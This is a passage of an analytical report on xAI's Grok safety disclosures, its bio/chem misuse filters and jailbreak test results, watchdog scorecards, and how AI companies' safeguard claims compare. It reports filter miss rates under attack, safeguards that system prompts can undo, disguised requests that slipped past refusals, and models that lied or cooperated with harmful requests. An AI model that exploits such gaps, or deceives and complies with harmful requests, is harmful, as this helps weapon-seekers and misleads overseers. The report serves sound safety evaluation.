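The card describes three safeguards against such help. xAI trained Grok to refuse requests that show a clear intent to cause serious harm. It repeated this policy and added a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). It also deployed filters for biological and chemical weapons "across all product surfaces".

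To test refusals, xAI wrote thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent and had another model judge the answers. The API and consumer versions of Grok 4 both had an answer rate of 0.00. With jailbreaks in the user's message, the rate stayed at 0.00 for the API version and was 0.01 for the consumer version. With jailbreaks in the system prompt, which only API customers can write, the rate was 0.01. Because xAI rounded to two decimal places, 0.00 could mean as many as 9 answers in a set of 2,000 requests, and 0.01 as many as 29.

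These rates are still low, but the requests covered many kinds of crime, including fraud and hacking, and xAI didn't give a separate rate for weapons. The requests were also openly criminal, so the test doesn't measure how Grok responds when someone making a weapon hides that purpose and asks about laboratory methods as a student would. In another test, where a model uses tools to carry out harmful tasks, Grok 4 complied 14% of the time without a jailbreak.

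The topic filters should help most with questions that have no stated purpose, but xAI reported no results for such questions. Readers don't know how many dangerous questions the filters missed, how many harmless ones they blocked, or whether anyone tried to defeat them. It is also unclear whether the filters checked only the user's question or Grok's answer as well. xAI concluded that with its mitigations Grok 4 presented "a low risk" of malicious use, but it gave no further argument for this in the card.

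A small check by AI Lab Watch makes the low answer rates harder to accept. In the week after xAI published the card, Grok 4 still answered a direct question about making a chemical weapon. A week later it refused. One question proves little about an average over thousands, but a model with an answer rate near zero should refuse a question that plain. The review suggested that xAI's test requests might be unrealistic, for example because they all state a wish to do harm. Another possible explanation is that xAI described and tested a safeguard before all its users had it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* was later updated to note that xAI had apparently added its instructions against misuse to the system prompt in late August.

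### Five steps and a limit of 1 in 20

xAI's Risk Management Framework, published with the card, is more specific about what Grok should not help with. xAI identified five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon at which it restricts "detailed information or substantial assistance".

| Step | What xAI restricts |
|---|---|
| Planning | Ideas or plans for creating a pathogen or chemical weapon that could cause severe harm |
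| Circumvention | Ways around controls on restricted supplies and equipment |
| Materials | Acquiring or producing pathogens and chemicals on official control lists |
| Theory | How certain traits of pathogens work, such as how easily they spread, and how to alter them |
| Methods | Laboratory work specific to pathogens that infect animals |

xAI drew up the list with SecureBio, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the research organisation RAND and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. Google had kept its equivalent analysis secret, so this is one subject on which xAI told the public more. The list also shows that the filters were meant to cover much more than requests with criminal intent. A virologist could run into the restrictions on theory and methods every day, which makes the missing rate of false alarms more important. Chemical weapons get less attention,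 since those two steps concern only pathogens.

Grok may still answer restricted questions from some vetted users, such as safety auditors and large businesses under contract, and may give information that anyone can easily find, for example through an internet search.

The framework's release criterion is an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". xAI measures this rate on a private set of restricted and harmless biology and chemistry questions that it developed with SecureBio. A numerical limit is useful because a company can fail to meet it. Anthropic had declined to set one for its safeguards as a whole.

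How much protection the limit gives depends on which questions get through. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would need an average of 20 attempts per answer, or 1,200 for 60 answers. That would be tedious, and a company that watched for repeated attempts would have a good chance of noticing. But the questions that get through may be concentrated in one step. If each of the five steps made up a fifth of the questions, Grok could answer almost a quarter of those on one step, refuse all the rest, and stay within the limit.

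Jailbreaks are a bigger problem, and xAI didn't say whether the limit applies when users try to get around the safeguards. Even if it does, a model could meet the limit and still have a universal jailbreak, because the limit is an average over many attacks. AI Lab Watch therefore argued that xAI should have people attack the safeguards and should plan to fix weaknesses quickly.

The framework contains little about catching such an attacker. xAI wrote that it monitors Grok's public conversations on the social network X and may cut off accounts involved in an imminent threat. Someone planning an attack would presumably use a private chat. xAI noted that most AI use is private, which limits what reports from other people can reveal.

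Neither of xAI's two documents reports whether Grok 4 met the 1 in 20 criterion for release. The Grok 4 card gives answer rates of 0.00 to 0.01, well under the limit of 0.05, but those rates come from the openly criminal requests, while the criterion applies to the questions developed with SecureBio. xAI may have tested the model on those questions and not published the result.

The standard may also not have been very binding. The framework has a similar criterion for honesty, which a model meets if it lies on fewer than half the questions in a test called MASK. About a week later, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied on 71.9% of them. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. AI Lab Watch objected that the criterion makes no exception for such cases. The criterion itself makes none, but elsewhere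 in the framework xAI said that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular test. Under that clause, xAI could also release a model that exceeded the 1 in 20 limit.

### The first results for the filters

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), dated 19 September, covers a cheaper and quicker model. It is slightly more informative about policy, with a list of twelve kinds of crime that Grok must not assist, including making CBRN weapons. The answer rates were again between 0.00 and 0.01. Grok 4 Fast scored 54.5% on VCT, below Grok 4 but still more than twice the average for experts. On the filters, xAI wrote only that they "remain deployed".

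The Grok 4.1 model card of 17 November finally gave error rates for xAI's filters. xAI had built a "new and more robust" input filter and tested it on questions seeking restricted biological or chemical knowledge.

| Questions | Share the filter missed | Share missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology | 3% | 20% |
| Restricted chemistry | 0% | 12% |

These are the most useful figures on safeguards that xAI published in 2025. The filter missed one biology question in five when xAI tried to trick it. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would have an almost even chance of getting past it within three tries. xAI described this filter as more robust than the old one, so the filter that had protected Grok 4 since the summer was probably worse.

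Grok can still refuse a question that gets past the filter. If it refused these questions as reliably as it refused openly criminal requests with jailbreaks, it would answer fewer than 1 in 100 of the biology questions under attack. It would answer almost 1 in 5 if it responded to them as it does to ordinary science questions. xAI didn't test the filter and the model together, so the true figure could be anywhere in that range.

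This also leaves it partly unclear whether Grok 4.1 met the release criterion. The answer rate can't be higher than the filter's miss rate, so a 3% miss rate would meet the 5% limit for plain questions if the test used the same questions as the criterion. Under attack, Grok 4.1 might have met the limit or exceeded it several times over. xAI didn't mention the criterion in the card. It also gave no false-alarm rate, although its private test set includes harmless questions. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much of the filter's low miss rate comes from blocking harmless biology questions too.

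In the same card, xAI admitted that it had mistakenly used only the English requests in its refusal test for the earlier cards, although the test covers six languages. The rates of 0% to 1% reported for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast therefore don't measure how those models respond to harmful requests in Russian or Chinese. On the full set, the two versions of Grok 4.1 answered 5% and 7% of harmful requests. xAI didn't publish corrected results for the older models, so readers can't tell whether Grok 4.1 was more willing to help or whether Grok 4 had always been weaker in other languages. xAI was right to publish the correction, which also shows how easily outsiders can miss an error in a company's internal test.

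### The figures disappear again

At the end of December, xAI rewrote its framework to comply with California's new AI transparency law. xAI's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (2025) keeps the list of restricted steps and the limit of 1 in 20. It uses the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. xAI had previously focused on events with more than 100 deaths. xAI added that it would check how well its mitigations worked before releasing a model. It still listed only the kinds of results it "may publish".

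xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, says that the input filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted knowledge. The same claim appeared in November, but this time the table of error rates is missing, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the 20% had improved. Outside testers examined an early version of the model, with a focus on catastrophic risks. xAI didn't name them or report what they found.

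xAI seems to have reused parts of the previous card's text in the Grok 4.20 card without checking them against the new results. It wrote that Grok 4.20, like Grok 4.1, did worse than humans on a set of questions about genetic cloning. But the card's table lists a score of 67% for Grok 4.20 and a human baseline of 60%, so the text understates the model's ability in biology.

In an automated audit described in the card, Grok 4.20 cooperated with harmful requests 32% of the time when a system prompt encouraged it to, twice the rate of Grok 4. xAI attributed the increase to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. xAI uses the system prompt as one of its safeguards, but API customers can write their own, so this improvement can both strengthen the safeguard and make it easier to undo.

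In June 2026, xAI dropped the numerical criterion too. Its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework (2026) has neither the limit of 1 in 20 nor the list of restricted steps. xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds the risks "acceptable", after reviewing "risk tiers" that the document doesn't set out. Outsiders can't tell when xAI has broken this promise, although it sounds stricter than the old criterion. A week later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh place in the AI Safety Index.

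The next two model cards also changed the argument for release. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from July, describes the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "sub-threshold". xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, places the new model below the framework's safety thresholds, but the June framework contains no such numerical thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on VCT without safeguards, compared with 60% for the API version of Grok 4, whose biological abilities had been xAI's reason for deploying filters. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the older test left out the questions with images. But it is hard to see why a model at least roughly as capable should now count as safely below a threshold, and xAI didn't explain why.

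xAI also based that verdict on "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor". The beginner at the centre of the other companies' thresholds may gain much more from a model than a trained person does, and the card doesn't discuss beginners.

The Grok 4.6 card gives the most detail on refusals of any in the series. The model refused every dangerous request in xAI's own biology and chemistry sets, up from 97.9% and 96.7% for Grok 4.5. It also refused 90.7% of the most severe questions in a set where the user shows no malicious purpose but the answer could help with a weapon. It did not refuse about 1 in 11, which would have exceeded the old limit if xAI had counted these as restricted questions. The filters might have stopped some of them, since xAI ran most tests in that part of the card without its full safeguards. But the filters now run only "on some deployment surfaces", whereas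 in 2025 they ran on all of them.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | With jailbreaks | Filter error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 0% (English only) | 0% to 1% (English only) | None |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 0% (English only) | 0% to 1% (English only) | None |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 5% to 7% | 0% to 2% | 0% to 3%, or 12% to 20% under attack |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 0% | 0% to 2% | None |
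| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 0.93% | 0.04% to 3.9%, depending on the test | None |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because xAI changed its tests along the way.

The first published results on Grok's biological refusals from a named outside tester came in September 2026. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported that LatchBio had given AI models routine biological tasks and 46 dangerous ones disguised as ordinary research. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model in the comparison scored above 50% on both.

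xAI presented this as a success, and compared with its rivals it was one. The company said that it considers wrongly refusing legitimate biologists as serious a risk as helping someone with malicious aims, and by that standard a balanced score is what it should want. But Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about two in five of the disguised tasks. With only 46 of them the figure is imprecise, but it is very far from the 100% that xAI had reported on its own questions three weeks earlier.

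## How watchdogs graded the disclosures

Five outside groups graded or tracked what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI disclosed about safety in 2025. Three gave each company an overall safety score, and all three put Anthropic first of the four and xAI last. Those scores are a poor guide to biological and chemical safeguards, because most of the marks were for other things, such as safety research, whistleblowing policies and company structure. Only one of the five directly compared the safeguards the four companies described for their strongest models.

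### The four companies' misuse safeguards compared

That comparison came from AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone. In 2025 he kept a scorecard of companies' safety practices and added a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine whether companies' test results supported their safety claims. In the launch post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he wrote that he might extend the site to safeguards because a company had just said its safety case depended on them.

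Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch had little confidence in the older argument that models lacked dangerous abilities. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he asked companies to explain how they interpreted their results and "what would change their mind", which he thought should be easy.

On 27 August 2025, a week after the date on xAI's Grok 4 model card, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared the four companies' new claims about their safeguards.

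| Company | Models judged | Verdict on safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | A "reasonable outline" of a plan and "decent evidence" that the safeguards are fairly robust, but not "a full valid safety case" |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | The same, though less strongly than for Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | A report with "almost no information about its safeguards" |
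| xAI | Grok 4 | "Dubious" claims |

Stein-Perlman complained that Google had not even said that it used classifiers to block dangerous answers. xAI had said that it used filters, but had not explained what it meant by the term or how well the filters worked. He also pointed out that Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin.

He acknowledged that xAI might have left sarin out on purpose and built narrow but effective filters. That seems unlikely, because xAI restricted help with producing chemicals on official control lists, including sarin, in the framework it published with the Grok 4 card.

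The post does not explain what a full safety case would have needed. An obvious candidate for Anthropic is a target that its safeguards could have failed to meet, and for OpenAI, a measurement of how often its whole system stops a realistic attack.

Stein-Perlman also wrote that some companies' measures seemed adequate "if enabled", but that it was unclear whether they were in place all the time. When he wrote this, Anthropic's blocking classifiers had already been off for about three months on the platforms its contractors used, and nobody outside the company could have known.

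The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a company could do well in it by blocking every question about biology. In a comment under the post, Kaj Sotala described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The answer stopped mid-sentence at "biological monitoring", and he suspected that the biological filters had cut it off. One anecdote doesn't show how often false alarms happen, and Anthropic had not published measurements of them for the classifiers it launched with Opus 4.

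Stein-Perlman was much more worried about the theft of model weights and about models that pursue goals of their own than about this kind of misuse. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that a company only has to avoid adding to what attackers can already get from open, stolen or poorly protected models, and that the methods for doing so are largely known. He also expected everyone to notice the problem before it became catastrophic, at which point companies could stop offering the models widely. But if the first successful attack used a pandemic pathogen, there might be no such warning.

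### How little the safeguards counted

The older scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025), has seven categories. The one closest to this report's subject, "Misuse prevention", carries 12% of the weight. The overall scores below are from 13 July, and the September figures are from the last version before Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site.

| Company | Misuse prevention, July | Misuse prevention, September | Overall, July |
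|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 4% | 21% |
| xAI | 0% | 1% | 3% |

Between the two versions, OpenAI published its system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and its mark for misuse prevention nearly doubled. At the July weight, the increase amounted to about half a percentage point of the overall score (4 × 0.12 = 0.48). Google's mark did not change, although it released Deep Think with new safeguards over the same period.

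The marks look very low beside the verdicts in the August post. One company with "decent evidence" got 14%. This is probably partly because the category covers preparation for models that can enable a catastrophe, which is a higher standard than protecting the models of 2025. The percentages are also rough. Stein-Perlman called them "largely judgment calls" and wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers". His words are also more useful for judging the safeguards of 2025, because they distinguish a company that gave weak evidence from one that gave none.

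### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published two editions of its *AI Safety Index* in 2025. For the summer edition, FLI collected public documents until 24 June and sent the companies a survey. A panel of outside academics and governance experts then gave each company a letter grade in six domains. Panelists decided for themselves how to weight the indicators within each domain. FLI averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains equally.

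FLI published that edition on 17 July, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, so it came too early to cover the new safeguards at OpenAI, Google or xAI. The panel had also finished grading too early to consider Grok 4's launch without a safety report. Anthropic had already published its safeguards report, but FLI's summary instead praised the company for "the only human participant bio-risk trials".

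One reviewer criticized even the leading companies' tests, writing that the reasoning linking a test to a risk was "usually absent" and that there was little reason to think companies would detect dangerous abilities in time.

The Future of Life Institute's winter edition used evidence up to 8 November, by which time all four companies had published something about their safeguards. These are its grades in the three domains closest to this report's subject.

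| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (tests and outside review) | B | B | C+ | D |
| Current harms (including safety benchmarks) | C+ | C- | C | F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Overall, all six domains | C+ | C+ | C | D |

xAI had received an F for risk assessment in the summer, so it gained something by publishing a model card. FLI explained the remaining gap by the card's lack of detail, and it urged xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4. It also had advice for Anthropic, which should give clearer evidence that its safeguards could meaningfully reduce the risks they were meant to address.

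None of the domains is specific to biological safeguards. The most direct measure is a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety, which tests for bioweapon misuse along with at least four other problems, including deception and overconfidence. The set is one of seven indicators in one of the six domains. If a panelist had weighted everything equally, bioweapon misuse would have determined less than half of 1% of the overall grade (1/6 × 1/7 × 1/5).

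Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also advises xAI. The connection doesn't seem to have helped xAI, whose only F in these three domains was in the one that used the benchmarks. Still, FLI could have avoided the appearance of a conflict by mentioning the connection next to the results.

The choice of models mattered more. FLI graded each company on one flagship model: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. That left out Google's Deep Think and its new safeguards, so the index could place Google close to OpenAI without contradicting Stein-Perlman, who saw a wide gap between the two on safeguards.

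The same rule probably explains why the winter edition makes the surprising claim that no company had conducted human uplift trials. Anthropic had run such trials for Opus 4, and OpenAI had tested novices with ChatGPT agent, but neither was the flagship under review. Elsewhere the report says, more accurately, that Anthropic had no such trial in its latest round of risk assessment.

Two of the ten indicators for information sharing concern FLI itself: whether a company answered FLI's survey, and whether it endorsed FLI's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. The survey produces useful facts. For example, Google DeepMind acknowledged in it that it pays its outside evaluators. But the second indicator measures a policy position more than openness, because a company can disclose its safeguards fully and still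 disagree with FLI about superintelligence.

### Grades for promises and for openness

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, grades only their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A practice scores 0% if the framework never mentions it and 25% if the framework partially addresses it. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher initially scored governance and another scored everything else, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

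| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

"Treating risks" covers safeguards against misuse, as well as security and protection against misbehaving models. The companies rank in the same order here as in Stein-Perlman's comparison, and xAI scored lowest of all twelve companies, at 5%. Yet xAI matched Google on identifying and analysing risks and scored higher on governance. It did particularly well on modelling how an attack might happen, where only Meta scored higher, presumably because xAI had published which steps towards a weapon it restricts.

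SaferAI's first ratings drew on model cards and research papers as well as frameworks. They gave xAI 0 out of 5 and Anthropic 2.2, according to *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024). Stelling and colleagues later dropped the model cards and papers because they vary too much to compare fairly, and because a paper may describe something the company did only once. This makes the ratings more consistent, but it also means that the attack tests in the Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent reports did not count toward the scores.

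SaferAI also helped with the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third with 24%, ahead of Google. The paper discloses this several times. G42's score doesn't affect the order of the four companies here, but an adviser who knows the criteria can presumably help a company meet them on paper.

The Midas Project, the watchdog that noticed xAI's missed deadline in May, tracked a narrower set of promises. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the frameworks that companies had agreed to publish by the Paris summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) reported in a press release that most signatories, including xAI, had "failed to live up to every component of the promise". It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with policies that specifically addressed biological weapons. This assessment came three months before any of the four companies released a model that depended on safeguards,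 so it shows which companies had planned for the problem but not how well they handled it.

Stanford's 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index (Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how open they are about many subjects besides safety. Its 100 indicators include new ones on how companies acquire data and monitor use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and xAI got 14. OpenAI, which placed second in 2023, came second to last among the six companies scored every year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also criticises Google for its long delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 documents.

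This index has little to do with the safeguards, partly because of the models it covers. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, which came before either company's first release that relied on safeguards. OpenAI and Google also wrote their own reports for the index, while the Stanford team wrote those for Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI published unusually detailed evidence about biological misuse but still ranked low because it was secretive about much else.

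### Google DeepMind on two scorecards

AI Lab Watch's scorecard, dated mid-July 2025, placed Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. Four days later, FLI announced the opposite order (Hardin, 2025, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*). SaferAI also placed OpenAI ahead, by 13 points.

AI Lab Watch and SaferAI both publish their weights, so readers can see where the difference comes from. AI Lab Watch multiplies each category's score by its weight and adds up the results. Google's 56% for safety research, for example, contributes 7.8 points (0.14 × 56).

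| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Points for Google DeepMind | Points for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| Preventing models from scheming | 21% | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Safety research | 14% | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Extreme security | 12% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Planning | 6% | 1.6 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 21 | 17 |

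Google's lead came from its research, its planning and its work on models that might deceive their developers. OpenAI was ahead on risk assessment, misuse and sharing information, the categories that matter most for the 2025 disclosures.

SaferAI gives no marks for research. It weights its four dimensions equally, so the 23-point gap on governance accounts for almost 6 of the 13 points between the companies (23 ÷ 4). Stelling and colleagues found that Google relied more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". By the same standard, Google scored one point below Meta, although AI Lab Watch had given Google 21% and Meta 5%.

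Google gained points on one scorecard for what its researchers had done and lost points on the other for what its framework left open. Both judgments can be right. On the measures closest to misuse safeguards, OpenAI was ahead on both scorecards, which the totals alone don't show.

### What a mark for publication can show

All five groups relied mainly on what companies chose to publish. If a company reported no safety work, graders could not tell whether it had done any. After the Grok 4 launch, Dan Hendrycks had insisted that xAI was doing more than it reported.

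FLI acknowledged that companies' control over disclosure makes it hard to separate poor transparency from poor practice, and that it had to assume official reports were truthful. Stelling and colleagues said they might underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. They cited the release of Grok 4 without a model card as an example of poor follow-through.

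They reply that the criteria cover practices a company ought to document publicly. They accept that detailed promises may expose a company to legal liability, but argue that frameworks are supposed to create this kind of accountability. This is a good defence of marking a company down for silence, but the mark still doesn't measure how well the company's safeguards protect against misuse.

Aviation and nuclear power may be an unfair standard for such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues agree that the low scores may be natural at this stage. They also calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so even Anthropic could have gained 20 points by copying what other AI companies had already promised.

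Anthropic led every overall safety ranking of 2025, although its contractor platforms ran without the blocking classifiers from May onwards. Watchdogs could not have learned this from public documents, since Anthropic had not noticed it either. Their grades may still have been accurate for the product that ordinary customers used, but they also gave Anthropic credit for a description of its safeguards that was not true of every platform.

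In November 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4.1's biology filter missed 20% of restricted questions under attack, but it left the error rates out of its next model card. Google had published no such rate for Deep Think, so nobody could criticise it for a bad one. xAI deserves some credit for publishing the figure, because a known weakness is easier to judge and fix than an unknown one. A grader looking for evidence of strong protection might still see little reason to reward it. If graders reward only good results, companies have a reason to publish only those.

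There is weak evidence that companies that disclose more also have stronger safeguards. In Gray Swan's jailbreak tests, a single attack on chemical weapons questions succeeded about four times as often against a Google model as against one from OpenAI, which had disclosed more in 2025. But the tests used newer models, and by then Google was publishing much more about its safeguards. It is plausible that companies with good test results are more willing to publish them, in which case graders are right to be suspicious when a company doesn't, though one pair of models can't establish this.

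The scorecards seem most reliable on the narrower question of whether a company has given outsiders enough information to check its claims. On that question, Stein-Perlman's ranking of the four companies fits the documents well.

### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, added Mistral and raised the number of indicators to 37. The three leading companies' overall scores had hardly changed since the winter.

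| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 boundary. Two panelists had left and one had joined, so a change this small means very little. The report's grade table shows the C, but a sentence in its results section still lists a C+. OpenAI also overtook Anthropic in risk assessment, where FLI credited it with broader tests and more varied outside testers.

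xAI's fall is too large to explain in this way. Its fourth place in the winter had been narrow, only 0.05 points ahead of the Chinese company Z.ai, but by the summer it had lost almost half its score. For the first time since the index began, it did not answer the survey. FLI found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at xAI and no procedure that linked its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The panel reached this verdict on evidence from before xAI removed the limit of 1 in 20 from its framework.

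Reviewers also accused the industry of a "moving goalpost", because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if they approached their own limits. Weaker promises matter most if safeguards against weapons fail, because pausing is the only option left when a company cannot make a model safe enough to release.

The index still had no separate grade for misuse safeguards, including biological ones, and AI Lab Watch, which had graded them, had stopped grading. FLI added two indicators to its domain for current harms, one on safety incidents and one on military use. It mentioned Anthropic's classifiers under existential safety, as one of several constructive efforts that the panel judged "entirely inadequate" for that much larger problem.

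## The four accounts side by side

The table compares what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each published about the safeguards on one of its models. "Not stated" means that the company's safeguards documents for that model don't cover the point. The company may still have had the measure.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model described | In outline: a beginner who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months | Two pathways, one for novices and one for experts | In outline: a low-resourced actor who needs many exchanges | Five steps to restrict; type of attacker not stated |
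| Type of filter named | Classifiers on prompts and answers | A topic classifier, then a reasoning monitor | Not stated | Model-based topic filters |
| Filter performance reported | 64.6% to 100% blocked, depending on the test | Recall of 96.0% and 83.8%, precision of 73.7% and 64.7% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human testing of the safeguards reported | Two large tests of earlier classifiers, little detail on the launch version | 16 biologists, a novice trial and outside testers | Red teaming, without results | Not stated |
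| Outside testers of the safeguards named | Not stated, though HackerOne ran the bug bounty | FAR.AI and the UK and US government institutes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Monitoring | Offline classifiers, and searches for jailbreaks on sale | Automated scans and human review, with account bans | Offline automated and human review, with possible bans | Public conversations on X |
| Trusted access | Vetted exemptions | Planned | Not stated | Some vetted users |
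| Argument for sufficiency | Published, with a forecast | Published, with a list of remaining risks | Internal safety case, not published | "Low risk", with no further argument |

Anthropic and OpenAI left few gaps in their disclosures. Google and xAI gave no figures for how well their filters work, which is the most serious gap because both relied on blocking dangerous answers. xAI published the steps it restricts but described almost no way of catching someone who keeps trying. Google explained how it would catch such a person but not what kind of filter it uses.

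OpenAI was also the only company to name the outsiders who had attacked its safeguards. Anthropic mentioned testing with "external partners" but named only HackerOne. Overall, though, Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch rated Anthropic's evidence above OpenAI's.

### Percentages that measure different things

The companies' figures are not comparable measures of the share of dangerous requests stopped, though treating them that way would put OpenAI far behind the other two. Anthropic's classifiers blocked 99.7% of a set of disguised biology questions. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even with jailbreaks, so it stopped at least 99%, allowing for rounding. OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content.

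Ranking the companies by these figures would be meaningless, because the figures describe different parts of each product. Anthropic counted what its classifiers stopped. OpenAI measured one monitor, leaving out the model's own refusals. xAI measured how often Grok failed to refuse, apparently without the topic filters. The test prompts also differed in difficulty. OpenAI deliberately included jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, while xAI's requests were openly criminal and covered subjects such as fraud.

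Anthropic's results show how much the choice of test set matters on its own. The same classifiers blocked 64.6% of the material from WMDP, the public set of stand-in questions, and 100% of the material from Anthropic's trial about planning an attack. If a fraction *m* of a combined test set came from WMDP and the rest from the trial, the block rate would be:

0.646*m* + 1.000(1 − *m*)

When *m* is about 0.46, the result is 83.8%, the same as OpenAI's figure. Anthropic could have accurately reported any figure from 65% to 100% for the same classifiers, depending on the test set it used.

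Anthropic and xAI both reported results on VCT, the virology test, but their figures aren't comparable because they measure different things. Anthropic's 72.3% for Opus 4 is the share of the material that its classifiers blocked, so a higher number means wider coverage. xAI's 71% for the consumer version of Grok 4 is the share of questions that the model answered correctly with its safeguards removed, so a higher number means a more capable and potentially more dangerous model.

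Precision, the share of flagged content that is actually dangerous, also depends on how much of the material is dangerous. A monitor that catches 83.8% of dangerous content and wrongly flags 1% of harmless content would have a precision of about 99% on a test where half the examples are dangerous. If only one exchange in 1,000 were dangerous, which is still probably far more than in ordinary use, its precision would fall to about 8%. OpenAI's precision of 64.7% on difficult examples therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary biology student should expect a false alarm.

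A common measure would need a set of questions that an outside body keeps secret, so that no company can train its filters on them. It would also need:

- plain and disguised questions about the same weapons and the same steps, along with harmless questions from working biologists;
- the complete product, with refusals, filters and account bans all switched on;
- both error rates, for dangerous questions answered and harmless ones blocked;
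- human attackers with the same skills, time and feedback, who can adapt when an attempt fails;
- a score for how useful the answers are compared with those of the unguarded model.

The hardest part would probably be agreeing on which questions are dangerous. xAI restricts many laboratory methods specific to pathogens that infect animals. OpenAI allows ordinary users to get general explanations of such work, and Anthropic aimed to block only a narrow class of information. A company with a narrow policy would look worse on a broad set of questions even if its filters worked exactly as intended. The outside body could score only the questions all four companies agree to block, but this would leave out the disputed ones, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may want the same answer.

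Gray Swan's tracker now provides part of such a measure for newer models, since it covers attacks on products from several companies, but it doesn't test account bans. In 2025, each company could already have provided a simpler partial measure by running VCT with and without its safeguards and publishing both scores. Those scores would still have needed careful interpretation, because a well-designed filter should let some of the questions through.

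### Which weapons the safeguards covered

All four companies discussed more than biological weapons, but most of the safeguards they described were for biology.

| Company | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refusal training and classifiers | Refusal training, with no classifiers at launch | Refusal training, with no classifiers at launch |
| OpenAI | Refusal training and two monitors | Within the High threshold, but no dedicated monitor described | Outside the High threshold |
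| Google | "CBRN" safeguards, not broken down by field | As for biological | As for biological |
| xAI | Refusal policy and filters | Refusal policy and filters | Refusal policy, with no topic filters described |

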